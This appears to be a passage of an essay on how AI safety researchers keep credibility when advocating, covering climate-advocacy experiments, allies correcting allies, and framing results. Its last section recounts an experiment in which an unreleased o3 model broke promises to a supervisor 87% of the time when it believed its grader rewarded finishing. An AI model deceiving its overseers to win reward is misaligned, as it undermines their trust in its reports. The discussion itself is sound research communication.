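In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether a scientist loses credibility by recommending action. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. In the most neutral version, he reported a finding, for instance that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action in general, or backed a particular policy.

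People found Wilson about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants as when he only reported evidence. His credibility fell slightly, and only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Ratings of scientists in general hardly changed in any version. Kotcher's team suspected that people were reacting to the policy rather than to the advocacy itself, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

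Kotcher's experiment tested Facebook posts, a mild form of advocacy, and did not cover opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience. It also included no openly partisan statements, as one of his co-authors points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Conservatives rated Wilson lower whatever he wrote. Partisanship seems to reduce credibility. In a separate experiment, about 3,700 Americans rated invented academics, and the more strongly an academic's posts leaned left or right, the less credible people found the academic and the research. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed Kotcher's results but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

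A newer Dutch experiment, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), found that advocacy made a professor seem slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more caring. The researchers had 996 people read his article about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version only gave the facts. In the other, he also told readers to get rid of their tiles, called for government action and mentioned that he had cleared his own garden. But people who worried little about climate change tended to find him less credible when he advocated, and the advocacy did not make readers feel more called to act. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so readers could react very differently to a call to halt AI development.

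Van Sebille and colleagues also cite research in which scientists lost much of their credibility if they urged people to save energy but used a lot themselves. Researchers who warn of extinction while working for a company that builds advanced AI may have the same problem. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has compared this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Such researchers can explain why they stay, but milder wording will not remove the apparent contradiction.

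All these experiments varied what the scientists themselves said, not what their allies said.

### Correcting an ally

AI safety groups have sometimes disowned people on their own side. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. PauseAI condemned the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and all other violence. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server.

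Any responsible group would reject arson, whether or not doing so helped its image. Correcting an ally's factual claim takes more judgement, because the researcher may be doing it mainly to look sensible by comparison. The comments on Shlegeris's post include a good example of an honest correction. When Yudkowsky misstated Carlsmith's 80% figure, a commenter quoted what Carlsmith's report really said, despite also thinking the report was importantly wrong. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. It was specific and checkable, and it weakened a criticism the commenter broadly agreed with.

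In the same exchange, Yudkowsky criticised the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is even more pessimistic than he is. He said Yampolskiy's supposed proof that nobody can align AI rests on a fallacy, a criticism other people can check. He also implied that Yampolskiy loves being an extremist, which is a guess about motive and doesn't correct any error in the argument.

A researcher who tells a journalist "I'm not one of those doomers" is only positioning themselves, because they haven't pointed out an error. Criticism of an ally is also suspicious if it starts only once the ally has become an embarrassment. A useful test is whether the researcher would object as readily to an equally large mistake in the other direction. Someone who criticises Yudkowsky for saying he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI should also criticise a colleague who says the risk is zero.

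A correction can be accurate even if it benefits the person who makes it. But outsiders learn less from seeing a correction once everyone knows that corrections win trust. In the earlier invented example, public criticism of a failed forecast raised the probability that the group was sound from 0.47 to 0.81, because unsound groups rarely criticised such errors. If unsound groups start criticising them as often as sound groups do, the probability stays at 0.47, and outsiders have to examine what the critic said and whether it was right.

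Researchers don't have time to correct every exaggeration an ally makes, but they have a stronger duty to do so when the exaggeration is about their own experiments, because they are the most likely to notice it.

### One finding reported three ways

The experiment on OpenAI's o3 model shows how much wording matters. These three reports of it are invented but use the real numbers.

| Report | Wording |
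|---|---|
| Bare | OpenAI's o3 broke its promise to a supervisor 87% of the time. |
| With scope and uncertainty | Researchers gave copies of an unreleased version of o3, without safety training, opposite beliefs about what its grader wanted. On one coding task, it broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. That gap of 78 points had been 16 points earlier in training. The team studied one training run, so other models may differ. |
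| With an extinction headline | Lying AI could wipe out humanity, OpenAI test shows |

A hostile reader could fairly call the bare report misleading, even though it doesn't mention extinction. It suggests that the public version of o3 breaks most of its promises. It omits the 9%, without which readers can learn little about reward-seeking from the 87%, and it omits that the researchers had trained the model to believe that its grader rewarded finishing at all costs. A reader who discovers this later has good reason to wonder what else the writer left out.

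A critic of the fuller report could still say that the invented documents may have made the model behave unnaturally, that the task was too simple to reveal much about real work, or that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without OpenAI's help. These are fair objections to the evidence, and further experiments could answer most of them.

The researchers could also add a numerical range. If each percentage came from 200 separate attempts (an invented number), the 95% range for the gap would be about 72 to 84 points. But this range covers only chance variation between attempts. It doesn't show how much the gap would differ in another training run, which nobody can calculate from one run. The researchers have to say so in words, which may reduce readers' trust in them somewhat, as the verbal warnings did in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. That reduction would be deserved,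 because a single run is limited evidence about other models.

The headline goes wrong at the word "shows". The team measured broken promises, and getting from there to extinction takes several more steps. Suppose someone accepts the estimate of 2.6% for extinction or disempowerment, and the experiment persuades them to raise the chance that ordinary training fails from 30% to 33%. Their new total is:

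0.9 × 0.33 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.029

An increase from 2.6% to 2.9% might matter a great deal if the estimate is right, but it cannot support that headline. A hostile reader could fairly reject the headline and blame whoever wrote it, but it would be unfair to conclude that the 78-point gap is false. If an editor wrote the headline, the researchers are to blame only if they suggested or repeated it.

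A researcher who fears extinction can follow both Soares and Heninger by saying so in a separate sentence, with a probability and reasons. Most of those reasons will come from outside this experiment. Critics who dispute the claim about extinction will then have no excuse to ignore the measurement.
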